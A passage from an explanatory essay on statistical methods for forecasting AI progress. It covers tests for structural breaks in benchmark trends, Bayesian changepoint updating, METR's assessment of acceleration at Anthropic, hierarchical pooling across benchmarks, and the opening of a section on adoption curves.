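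and Jaffe and Sherburn's exact value is 26.5. Their best date for the break is 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before it, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, with an interval from 6.6 to 54. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0.

### The price of searching for a date

The cut-off of 3.8 is valid only if the analyst picked the date before she saw the data. Jaffe and Sherburn tried every release date that left at least three models on each side, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. With 17 models, that gave them about 12 dates, and they kept the one with the largest *F*. The largest of 12 *F* values will often exceed 3.8 by chance, even when there is no break. In 1960 Richard Quandt suggested using this maximum, and in 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how it behaves in large samples.

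With a small sample, an analyst can find the right cut-off by resampling:

1. Fit a single line to the real data and keep the errors.
2. Draw errors at random from that set and add them to the line, which makes an artificial series with no break.
3. Run the whole search on the artificial series and record its largest *F*.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often an artificial series beats the real one.

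Jaffe and Sherburn made 3,000 artificial series, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 reached 26.5. The correction mattered more for their second measure, the *performance multiplier*, which compares a model's final score with the experts' and ignores how much computing the model used. Its largest *F* was 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. If they had picked that date in advance, a value that high would turn up by chance about 0.8% of the time. The corrected figure is 12%, and most of the increase comes from having searched for the date. They rightly kept a single line for this measure.

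Resampling treats each error as independent, but in AI series a flaw in a few tasks can raise or lower the scores of a whole generation of models together. Shuffling the errors scatters these streaks, so the artificial series show fewer sustained swings than the real process, and the analyst will find breaks too easily.

Another safeguard is to run the same test on dates when nothing special happened. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested whether four events of 2022, including the launch of ChatGPT, changed the link between AI patents and public interest in AI, measured by Google searches. For each month of 2022, they compared one model of the surrounding 24 months with separate models for each half of that window. Eight months without a major event served as placebos. The best split was at February, a placebo, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th of 12.

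ChatGPT may still have changed a great deal. The data stop in December 2023, and American patent applications normally appear 18 months after filing, so inventions that ChatGPT prompted would not start to appear until 2024. Rafe and Das also found that the estimated shift in the link was largest around the launch, and they call the test exploratory. But an analyst who tested only the famous months would not have learned that an ordinary month could score higher.

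The break date found by the search is uncertain too. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of draws and at GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, in 20%. Holding the date fixed narrows the interval for the new doubling time from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8, which understates the uncertainty because the date isn't known.

Part of the TasteVal break is a jump. Opus 4.5 had a compute multiplier of 0.12 in late November 2025, and GPT-5.2 had 0.28 less than three weeks later. Fitting two separate lines allows for this jump, and growth is still faster after it. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced the lines to meet, the new doubling time was 2.5 months. When they dropped the two newest models, it was 3.0 months, with a break in 82% of draws. So the change of slope doesn't depend on a single outlier or on how they treat the jump.

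The performance multiplier for the same runs doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so progress in AI's research skill may not have sped up fivefold. This multiplier can differ from the compute multiplier because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end. A model that finishes slightly ahead of the experts will have passed their final score much earlier. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times the experts'. The compute multiplier is the right measure for forecasting how much computing time AI can save researchers, but the evidence for a break is weak when forecasting how good the results will be.

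### A bend can pass for a break

A large *F* is evidence against a single straight line, but a smooth curve can give a large *F* even without a break. For example, 17 evenly spaced points exactly on the curve $y = t^2$ have no break, but splitting them in the middle gives an *F* of 99. Jaffe and Sherburn's single line was too high in the middle of the period and too low at both ends, which a gradual bend would also cause.

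The difference matters for forecasts. After a break, growth stays at its new rate, but on a bending curve it keeps getting faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore compares seven shapes of trend. They include one straight line, a line with a single break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that steepen at different speeds. To decide whether the break is worth including, Epoch AI uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978:

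$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\left(\frac{S}{n}\right) + k\ln n$$

Here *S* is the sum of squared errors, *k* is the number of quantities the analyst estimated, and the model with the lowest value is preferred. In TasteVal's data, moving from one line to two lowers the first term by about 26 and raises the second by about 8.5, because the analyst has to estimate two more coefficients and the date of the break. The break is therefore clearly worth including.

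The April 2024 kink that Ho and colleagues found had weaker support because their search so often gave false positives. Later data have helped more than any test on the earlier data. Cotra put the ECI's growth at 15.5 points a year in January 2026. In September, Epoch AI put the top score's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If growth had been accelerating all along, the slope should have risen noticeably over those two years. A one-time change in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, fits the data better.

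Some researchers think the curve is about to bend the other way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-holding models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

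The comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as they partly acknowledge. They measured error on the same data they had used to fit the curves. They also fitted the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the sum, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds only 4.

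The paper's single S-curve also implied a ceiling that was soon exceeded. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection with a horizon of a little over two hours, so the fitted ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Within weeks of the paper, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of the estimate's interval was above that ceiling.

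Ge and colleagues have a more durable version, in which a model's horizon is the product of one S-curve for basic ability and another for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one flattens, so each new technique can hide the fact that the previous one has stopped producing gains. Their fit puts the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026. In METR's November update, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which doesn't support a slowdown since then. But a later technique could always delay the flattening further.

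Old data can't rule out an S-curve with a high ceiling. When such a curve has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling, its value is $1-f$ times that of the exponential it started on. At 10% of the ceiling, the shortfall is 10%, which is too small to notice. The shortfall reaches half a doubling, the size of ordinary measurement noise in the earlier example, only when the series is at about 30% of its ceiling. By then the series is less than two doublings from the ceiling.

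Faster-than-exponential growth is just as hard to detect early on. Suppose the doubling time is four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then goes to infinity after 40 months. After one year there have been 3.4 doublings instead of 3, a gap smaller than the noise in a single reading. After two years the gap is 2.7 doublings, which is easy to see.

### When the yardstick changes

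METR changed its measure twice in early 2026. In January it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added tasks that take people longer and removed flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The measured trend became much faster. The new suite gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Some of the speed-up came from re-scoring old models on a new task suite. GPT-5's horizon rose from a little over two hours to 3 hours 34 minutes, roughly two thirds of a doubling, while Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20, or 0.15 doublings. Because the models moved by different amounts, the slope changed too. A forecaster who joined old-suite readings to new-suite readings would count some of the effect of changing tasks as progress, and the error would depend on where she made the join. It is safer to use one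 suite for every model and treat the difference between suites as extra uncertainty about the slope.

The March correction went in the opposite direction, lowering the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. Measured from Opus 4.5 with a seven-month doubling time, Opus 4.6 went from 1.2 doublings above trend to just under 1, so about a fifth of the surprise came from a mistake in the curve fitting.

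Whether a model sets a record can depend on the success rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 set its record at a 50% success rate, but its time horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. METR also thought that the top of its confidence interval, over 20 hours, was probably noise from too little test data. A general improvement should raise both horizons, so when only one moves, a forecaster should suspect that the success curve has changed shape and look at individual tasks before changing her trend.

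### What one or two new readings can settle

Chow's test needs several readings after the break, but forecasters have to act sooner. Ryan Adams and David MacKay published a method in 2007 that updates after every reading. It tracks the *run length*, the number of readings since the last break. Since nobody knows when the last break was, the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible run length. She also sets a *hazard rate*, *H*, the chance that a break comes between one reading and the next.

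When a new reading $x_t$ arrives, each run either continues or ends:

$$P(r_t = r+1) \propto P(r_{t-1}=r)\,\pi_r(x_t)\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0) \propto H\sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r)\,\pi_r(x_t)$$

Here $\pi_r(x_t)$ is the probability density of the new reading, predicted from the last *r* readings. The forecaster multiplies each run's probability by this density, splits the result between the run continuing and ending, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A run length of 0 means that a new run starts with the next reading. She has no data for that run yet, so she judges its first reading by her prior, which should be wide.

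The calculation for the model that landed 1.5 doublings above the line assumes that the old trend is well established, that *H* is 1 in 20, and that readings after a break are spread around the old line with a standard deviation of 2 doublings. The reading's density is then 0.0089 under the old trend and 0.151 under a new one. Weighting these by 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.0084 and 0.0075, so the probability of a break is 0.0075 / (0.0084 + 0.0075), or 47%.

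The 47% depends heavily on the hazard rate. It would be 15% with *H* at 1 in 100 and 81% with *H* at 1 in 5. The basic method also makes no allowance for outliers. If the forecaster gives each reading a 5% chance of being an outlier, with a standard deviation of 2 doublings, the 47% falls to 33%.

She learns more from the second reading. If it is also 1.5 above the line, the probability of a break rises from 47% to 98%. If it is back on the line, she is 90% confident that the old trend never changed. If it is halfway between, at 0.75, it hardly favours either explanation.

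She then has to tell a one-time jump from faster growth, which takes much longer. Suppose growth really has doubled, from 2 to 4 doublings a year, each new reading falls exactly on the faster trend, and she knows in advance how much faster that trend would be. The Bayes factor in favour of faster growth is then 1.3 after one more reading, 2.7 after two, 12 after three and about 150 after four. She needs most of a year to be fairly sure, and the two explanations give forecasts for the end of that year that differ fourfold. Until she is fairly sure, she should publish a mixture of both forecasts.

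Newer methods don't remove this limit. *DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) replaces the run lengths with a neural network that shifts weight between learned regimes, so one model can represent both sudden breaks and slow drift. It can also represent a change in the noise while the average stays the same, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a string of outliers. But a neural network needs long series to train on, and a dozen record-holding AI models are far too few.

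### Mythos Preview

Forecasters faced a high point of this kind in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored well above the trend line through the company's earlier models, while Opus 4.7 was close to it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87.

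If that trend lasted, it would mean a doubling every three weeks, which is hard to believe, so the gap must contain a jump or an error. METR couldn't check the 87-hour figure because its tasks didn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The conversion also assumes that the AECI and the time horizon keep the same relationship far beyond the range where anyone has measured both.

I would be cautious about reading the two models as an outlier followed by a return to trend, because Opus 4.7 is a different model, not a second measurement of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic builds some models to be as capable as possible and others to be cheaper, a cheaper one can fall on the old trend line while the most capable models stay above it. In that case, an analyst would do better to fit separate lines to the two groups, as Epoch AI does with reasoning models.

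In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks that argument no longer holds given the scores of unreleased models, which became public through METR.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

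The main evidence is the AECI, which METR estimated has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 because of these models. A single step at Mythos Preview can't easily explain why several later models keep moving further from the earlier trend line, so the unreleased models are good evidence for a change of slope. They are weaker evidence than three independent readings, because one company built them in quick succession and probably reused much of the same work.

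Unreleased models have no release date, so an analyst who includes them has to use another date, such as the end of training. If she dates the public models by release, the newest points sit too far left and the line steepens. A two-month mismatch at the end of a one-year period would make steady growth look about 1.2 times as fast. That is too small to explain the estimate of 1.9, but it could explain much of the lower ones.

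Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores more trustworthy than theirs.

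TasteVal allows a rough check on the figure for all developers, because Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted their results against Epoch AI's public ECI. Before the break, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months or every 15.7 ECI points, which implies that the ECI was rising by about 13 points a year. After the break, it doubled every 3.0 months or every 4.6 points, which implies about 18 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is again about 1.4. Both rates are uncertain and come from a small set of models, but they fit a moderate speed-up across the industry better than a doubling. Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year suggests an even smaller speed-up.

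The choice of baseline also matters. Infobae reports that METR warned growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than in that period, the speed-up would be 1.5 rather than 1.9.

There are also doubts about the AECI itself. hugobowne notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that few benchmarks link it to Epoch AI's public scores. The two indices are therefore not directly comparable. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company records supports this caution. If Anthropic's performance on research tasks lags behind its benchmark scores, as he says OpenAI's does, a real break in the AECI may be weak evidence about research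 work.

Whether the new slope will last depends partly on what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI is speeding up AI research, each better model should speed it up further, and the AECI should keep accelerating instead of settling at 1.9 times the old rate. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding because its understanding changed several times during the work.

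Outsiders can't run the tests in this case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

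Many readers moved their forecasts earlier after the report. The public evidence gives good reason to believe that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster than before October 2025, but much less reason to put the speed-up at 1.9 times or to apply it to the whole industry. McCandlish says Anthropic will publish its own analysis within weeks. If it includes a dated score for every model, released or not, others can fit the two lines themselves.

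## How hierarchical models share a surprise across series

A forecaster who accepts that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster than before has to decide how much of that speed-up to expect in a different series, such as a robotics benchmark. A hierarchical model lets her calculate this by treating related series as draws from a common distribution and estimating how much they differ from one another.

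### Three ways to estimate five growth rates

Suppose four benchmarks have each grown by 2 doublings a year and a fifth has grown by 5, with a standard error of 0.5 on each figure. A forecaster could estimate each growth rate from that benchmark's data alone, which statisticians call *no pooling*. She would then accept the 5 as measured and learn nothing from it about the other four. Or she could assume that all five share a single rate, which is *complete pooling*, and average them. Her estimate for every benchmark would then be 2.6, about one standard error above the measured rate for the four and almost five below it for the fifth.

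*Partial pooling* lies between the two, and *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that some Bayesian statisticians recommend it as the default. It moves each estimate part of the way towards the group average:

$$\hat\theta_j = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_j^2}\,(y_j-\mu)$$

Here $y_j$ is the growth estimated from benchmark *j*'s own data, and $\mu$ is the group average. The variance within a series, $\sigma_j^2$, is the square of that benchmark's standard error. The variance between series, $\tau^2$, measures how much the true growth rates differ from one benchmark to the next. The fraction is the share of the gap between $y_j$ and $\mu$ that the forecaster treats as real. This is the same compromise between two bell curves described earlier, except that the prior now comes from the other benchmarks.

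The table holds the group average at 2 for the two partially pooled rows.

| Method | Four ordinary benchmarks | Fifth benchmark | Fifth, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 2 | 5 | 32 times |
| Complete pooling | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6 times |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.25 | 2 | 2.6 | 6 times |
| Partial pooling, τ = 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 21 times |

When τ is 0.25, benchmarks rarely differ by as much as 3 doublings, so the forecaster keeps a fifth of the gap and attributes the rest to noise. When τ is 1, she keeps four fifths. She also keeps less of the gap when the data are noisier. If the fifth benchmark's standard error were 1 instead of 0.5, the estimate in the last row would drop to 3.5.

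The statistician Charles Stein showed in 1956 that separate estimates are not the best choice for minimizing total squared error across three or more averages. The estimate for a single series can get worse even as the total error falls. If the fifth benchmark has broken away from the others, pooling improves the other estimates but worsens the fifth, which is the one the forecaster most wants to get right.

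### Estimating how much the series differ

The results in this example all depend on τ, which the forecaster can also estimate. Suppose she initially thinks 0.25 and 1 are equally likely. Readings of 2 on all of the first four benchmarks are 16 times as probable if τ is 0.25 as if it is 1, so she becomes 94% sure that τ is 0.25 and benchmarks grow at similar rates. A reading of 5 on the fifth is about 24,500 times as probable if τ is 1, which shifts the odds to roughly 1,500 to 1 that growth rates differ a lot.

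The surprise on the fifth benchmark also changes the forecaster's estimates for other benchmarks. After the surprise, she thinks growth varies more between benchmarks, so she gives each one's own data more weight. Suppose the data for a sixth benchmark show 3 doublings a year. Without the fifth benchmark in the group, she would estimate the sixth's growth at about 2.3 doublings a year, or 4.8-fold. With the fifth included, she estimates 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth. For a benchmark that nobody has measured yet, her 95% interval for growth widens from about 1.5–2.5 doublings a year to 0–4.

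With only five series, she can't estimate τ well. A τ of about 1.2 fits the data best, but anything from 0.6 to 2.9 is reasonable. Across that range, the estimate for the fifth benchmark moves from 3.8 to 4.9. If she also estimates the group average, it rises to 2.6, which raises the estimates for the four ordinary benchmarks slightly, to 2.1.

She might also doubt that one odd benchmark is evidence about the rest. The model above assumes that growth rates follow a bell curve, so it can fit a 5 only by widening the curve for every benchmark. Suppose instead that each benchmark has a 90% chance of coming from a tight group, with τ at 0.25, and a 10% chance of coming from a wide one, with τ at 2. The estimate for the fifth is then 4.8, and the sixth stays at 2.3. Both models fit the surprise, but only the first changes its forecasts for other benchmarks because of it. The choice depends on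 whether she thinks the fifth benchmark is an exception, and five growth rates are too few to tell.

### Learning from earlier breaks

A forecaster can also pool stretches of time. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, divide a series at its breaks and treat each stretch as a draw from a common distribution, like each benchmark in the example. The spread of that distribution measures how much one stretch tends to differ from the next, and the lengths of past stretches indicate how often breaks occur.

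To forecast a given date, the model first calculates the chance that the current stretch will last until then. If it does, the model keeps the current parameters. If a break comes first, the model draws new parameters from the common distribution and allows for further breaks in the same way. The final forecast averages these cases, weighted by their probabilities, so longer-range forecasts rely more on the history of breaks and less on the latest trend.

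In a 2004 working paper, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks in monthly data from 1947 to 1997. Their forecasts for the next five years had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points, against 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole history and 2.00 for one fitted to a moving five-year window. Most of the advantage came in 2001 and 2002, after rates had fallen sharply. In those years, the actual rate landed in the outer 10% of the forecast distribution about two thirds of the time for the model that allowed no new breaks, and never for theirs. All sixty monthly forecasts start from December 1997, so their errors overlap heavily and the result is closer to one test than to sixty independent ones.

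They also found that setting the prior on the spread between stretches too tight made the estimates for all the stretches bunch around the average. Once they loosened it, the results stopped changing. A forecaster of AI progress should be even more careful not to set this prior too tight. A new stretch of interest rates will probably resemble some earlier one, but there is less reason to expect that of AI.

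AI series are too short to estimate all this well, but a simple version shows how much they can say. Suppose breaks arrive at random at some unknown rate, and the forecaster has seen *k* of them in *T* years. If she starts with a vague prior on the rate, the chance of at least one break in the next *h* years is

$$1-\left(\frac{T}{T+h}\right)^{k+1/2}$$

One break in the seven years of METR's series implies an 18% chance of another within a year and 31% within two. The 18% is close to the one-in-five chance of a change used in the earlier hand-made forecast. The underlying rate is very uncertain, and could be anywhere from one break every 18 months to one every 65 years. Five series with one break each in seven years would narrow that range to one break every three to 18 years. But if the arrival of reasoning models caused all five breaks, they count as only one event, and the range would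 not narrow.

Earlier speed-ups can also suggest how large the next break will be. Ho and colleagues found a kink where the trend doubled in speed, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic, and the compute multiplier in TasteVal sped up 4.7-fold. Their average on a logarithmic scale is 2.6-fold, with a typical range of about 1.6 to 4.3. The list is badly biased because analysts published these figures after looking for accelerations. A distribution built from it would make slowdowns look rare without any evidence that they are.

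### Whether a break can be overdue

The formula assumes that a break is equally likely at any time, however long ago the last one was. *A New Structural Break Model with Application to Canadian Inflation Forecasting* (Maheu and Song, 2013) instead lets the length of each stretch between breaks follow a Poisson distribution. Lengths then cluster around an average, so a break becomes more likely as a stretch gets longer. That would be a good model for AI if its advances came at regular intervals.

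M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to look for regular intervals between improvements in the best available specifications of electronic components. They counted an advance whenever the best specification improved by more than about 26% between observations, and measured the gaps between advances for 204 specifications, such as memory clock speed. Within a specification, the standard deviation of the gaps averaged 79% of the mean gap. If advances came four years apart on average, most gaps would therefore be between one and seven years.

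M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether the timing of advances had any pattern by comparing it with randomly shuffled dates. When they shuffled dates across the whole period, the variation in gaps between advances differed from chance (p = 0.006). But the general pace of advances may also have drifted over two decades, and when they allowed for that by shuffling only within eight-year blocks, the p-value was 0.032. Because they ran four such tests, they required a p-value of 0.0125, and none of the block results met it. The paper therefore gives a forecaster little reason to think that an advance is due because the last one was long ago.

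*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied records in nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1, including 385 AI tasks. In every domain, the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one, which is the opposite of being "overdue". Records came in bursts, separated by long plateaus. The paper measured waits in attempts, so the result doesn't translate directly into months, and a record is a much smaller event than a break in the growth rate. Still, if a forecaster wants to move away from assuming a constant chance of a break, these data favour a somewhat higher chance soon after the last one.

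Yin and Wang also found that when tasks happen to start with a burst of records, they tend to pull away from the average for their domain, while tasks that stall fall further behind. A forecaster who pools progress on individual AI tasks should therefore expect τ to be large.

M'Hamdi and Jeong's results suggest that, at least in electronics, a jump is more likely to be a one-time gain than the start of faster growth. In 29 specifications that they picked by hand, 78% of episodes of rapid advance lasted a single observed year. When an advance had two further years of data, the first year accounted for 79% of the three-year gain on average. However, they only examined windows that began with an advance, and their definition of the frontier makes steps more likely.

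They also added 20 indicators, including whether a related specification had just advanced, to a simple model that forecast advances from each specification's own history. The additions made forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model gave an advance a 20–30% chance, one occurred 11% of the time. Borrowing from other series can make forecasts worse when the series are only weakly linked.

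### Series that move together

Pooling assumes that the series are *exchangeable*, a concept from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. This means that the forecaster's expectations wouldn't change if someone swapped the names of the benchmarks before she saw any data. If she expects coding scores to grow faster than robotics scores because companies train harder on code, the two are not exchangeable. She can often fix this by pooling within groups. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) does this within a single benchmark, the exam-style test MMLU, by grouping questions into subjects and subjects into domains.

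A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that safety benchmarks often agree more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another. For example, one test of social bias had a correlation of 0.57 with a reasoning test about matching records.

A harder problem is that scores on different benchmarks have common causes. The same models take all the tests, companies use similar training methods, and scores on many benchmarks approach the maximum at about the same time. Analysts measure this overlap by estimating how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for recent frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human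 intelligence tests.

*BenchScope* (2026) calculates the effective number of independent signals as $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of variation that the *i*th factor explains. For the five benchmarks where one factor explains 90% of the variation, the number is 1.2. A forecaster who saw all five jump would therefore have little more than one independent confirmation.

These correlations describe scores, but a forecaster needs to know whether *surprises* are correlated. Benchmarks can rank models similarly and still break from their trends at different times. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) partly separates these two kinds of correlation for 12 tests of how well models understand the physical world. The average correlation between the tests was 0.49, and it fell to 0.25 after the analysts removed what each test shared with a measure of general capability.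 About half the agreement therefore came from general capability, so a forecaster should expect a jump in general capability to show up in all 12 tests at once.

The calculation can include a common cause explicitly, as a time effect:

$$y_{jt} = g_j + f_t + e_{jt}$$

The growth of benchmark *j* in year *t* is the sum of its long-run rate $g_j$, an effect $f_t$ shared by all benchmarks that year, and noise specific to that benchmark. Suppose all five benchmarks show growth of 4 in the same year. For simplicity, they share one long-run rate, and the forecaster's prior for it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in each benchmark's growth also has a standard deviation of 0.5.

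If she leaves out the time effect, five readings of 4 outweigh the prior, and she estimates long-run growth at 3.7 doublings a year (13-fold), with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings. If she includes a time effect with a standard deviation of 0.5, she estimates 2.9 doublings a year (7.5-fold), with a standard deviation of 0.37. The model with the time effect attributes 0.9 doublings of the surprise to the long-run rate, 0.9 to the year and 0.2 to noise.

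Even an unlimited number of benchmarks, all at 4 in the same year, would raise the estimate only to 3.0. A second year with the same five benchmarks at 4 would raise it to 3.25. Her forecast for next year also depends on whether she assumes that the effect $f_t$ will persist. If it disappears, as it would after a one-time jump, she forecasts 2.9 doublings, and if it persists, she forecasts 3.8.

She can make the same error when dating a break. Solari (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation with Irregular Designs, Multi-Sequence Hierarchies, and Grouped/Latent-Group Designs*, describes a model in which several series break on the same dates but keep their own levels. Given those dates, the model treats the series as independent, so it multiplies the evidence from each one. If five series each gave odds of 3 to 1 for a break, the combined odds would be 243 to 1. But if one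 flawed set of tasks or one unusual AI model caused all five results, the odds should stay near 3 to 1, so a model with shared dates also needs a shared error term.

### What the ECI already pools

A forecaster who uses the ECI is in effect pooling completely across kinds of ability, because the index gives each AI model a single capability number. Ho and colleagues also add a mild penalty on large values, which works like a weak prior. If a model does unexpectedly well on a coding benchmark, its number goes up, and so does its predicted score on a maths benchmark it never took.

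The pooled capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, against a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. Pooling fails where companies specialise. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A company that suddenly concentrates on one skill can therefore produce a surprise that the index spreads over all skills.

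The index also depends on fewer benchmarks than it lists. On a logistic curve, a model's benchmark score responds to extra capability about one-thirteenth as strongly at 98% as at 50%. In a least-squares fit, a benchmark at 98% therefore has less than 1% of the influence of one at 50%. The newest models score near 98% on most older benchmarks, so a few hard ones largely determine their place on the index. Ho and colleagues warn that the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks is uncertain and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. An error in these estimates would shift all the newest models together and could look like a change in the trend.

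For the same reason, a jump in the ECI and a jump in METR's time horizon shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. The same new models produce both, and the two measures are closely related.

### When to refuse to pool

A forecaster shouldn't pool unconnected series. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one hierarchical model to nine AI agent benchmarks. It can compare results across them because some AI models and some scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) appear on several benchmarks. When two groups of results share no AI model or scaffold, the hierarchical model still estimates the difference between them, but that estimate comes entirely from the prior. The software's output looks the same in both cases, so the forecaster has to check the links herself.

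She should also leave out benchmarks close to their ceilings. A benchmark on which models already score 97% can hardly rise, however much models improve. If four of the five benchmarks in the group were like this, their low and similar growth rates would give a small $\mu$ and a small $\tau$, which would pull down the estimated growth rate of the fifth, the only one with room to show progress.

For some pairs of series, a surprise in one should move the forecast for the other in the opposite direction. In the audit of physical-world tests, scores on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning in video, were unrelated to scores on BLINK, a test of visual perception. Among models of equal general capability, though, the correlation was −0.36. If a model does surprisingly well on one of them and its general capability hasn't changed, the forecaster should lower her expectation for the other, but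 partial pooling would raise it.

When a forecaster can't tell from first principles whether to pool her series, she can compare forecasts made with and without pooling on held-out data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, fitted one model that treated its five tasks separately and one that partially pooled them. It chose the pooled model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. The trial had many participants to leave out, but a forecaster with five growth rates has only five cases. She can instead hold back the latest reading of every series, forecast it with and without pooling, and repeat this for earlier dates. If the two methods do about equally well but disagree about the next year, she should publish the range between their forecasts.

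## Adoption and revenue forecasts when growth leaves the expected curve

Adoption forecasts need a different prior from capability forecasts because adoption has a ceiling, which for many technologies is well below 100%. A forecaster who sets the ceiling too low will underestimate adoption for years and treat ordinary growth as surprising.

### Two curves with a ceiling

The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic:

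$$F(t) = \frac{m}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *F* is the share of firms using AI at time *t* and *m* is the ceiling. The date $t_0$ is the inflection point, when adoption is halfway to the ceiling. The speed *k* is the proportional growth rate at the very beginning, when *F* is far below *m*. At any time the rate is $k(1-F/m)$, so it falls steadily as *F* approaches *m*.

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that also describes why people adopt:

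$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \left(p + q\frac{F}{m}\right)(m-F)$$

The last bracket is the share of firms that will eventually adopt but haven't yet. Bass's coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the yearly rate at which those firms adopt on their own initiative. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, is the extra rate that comes from seeing others adopt, and its effect grows with the number of adopters.

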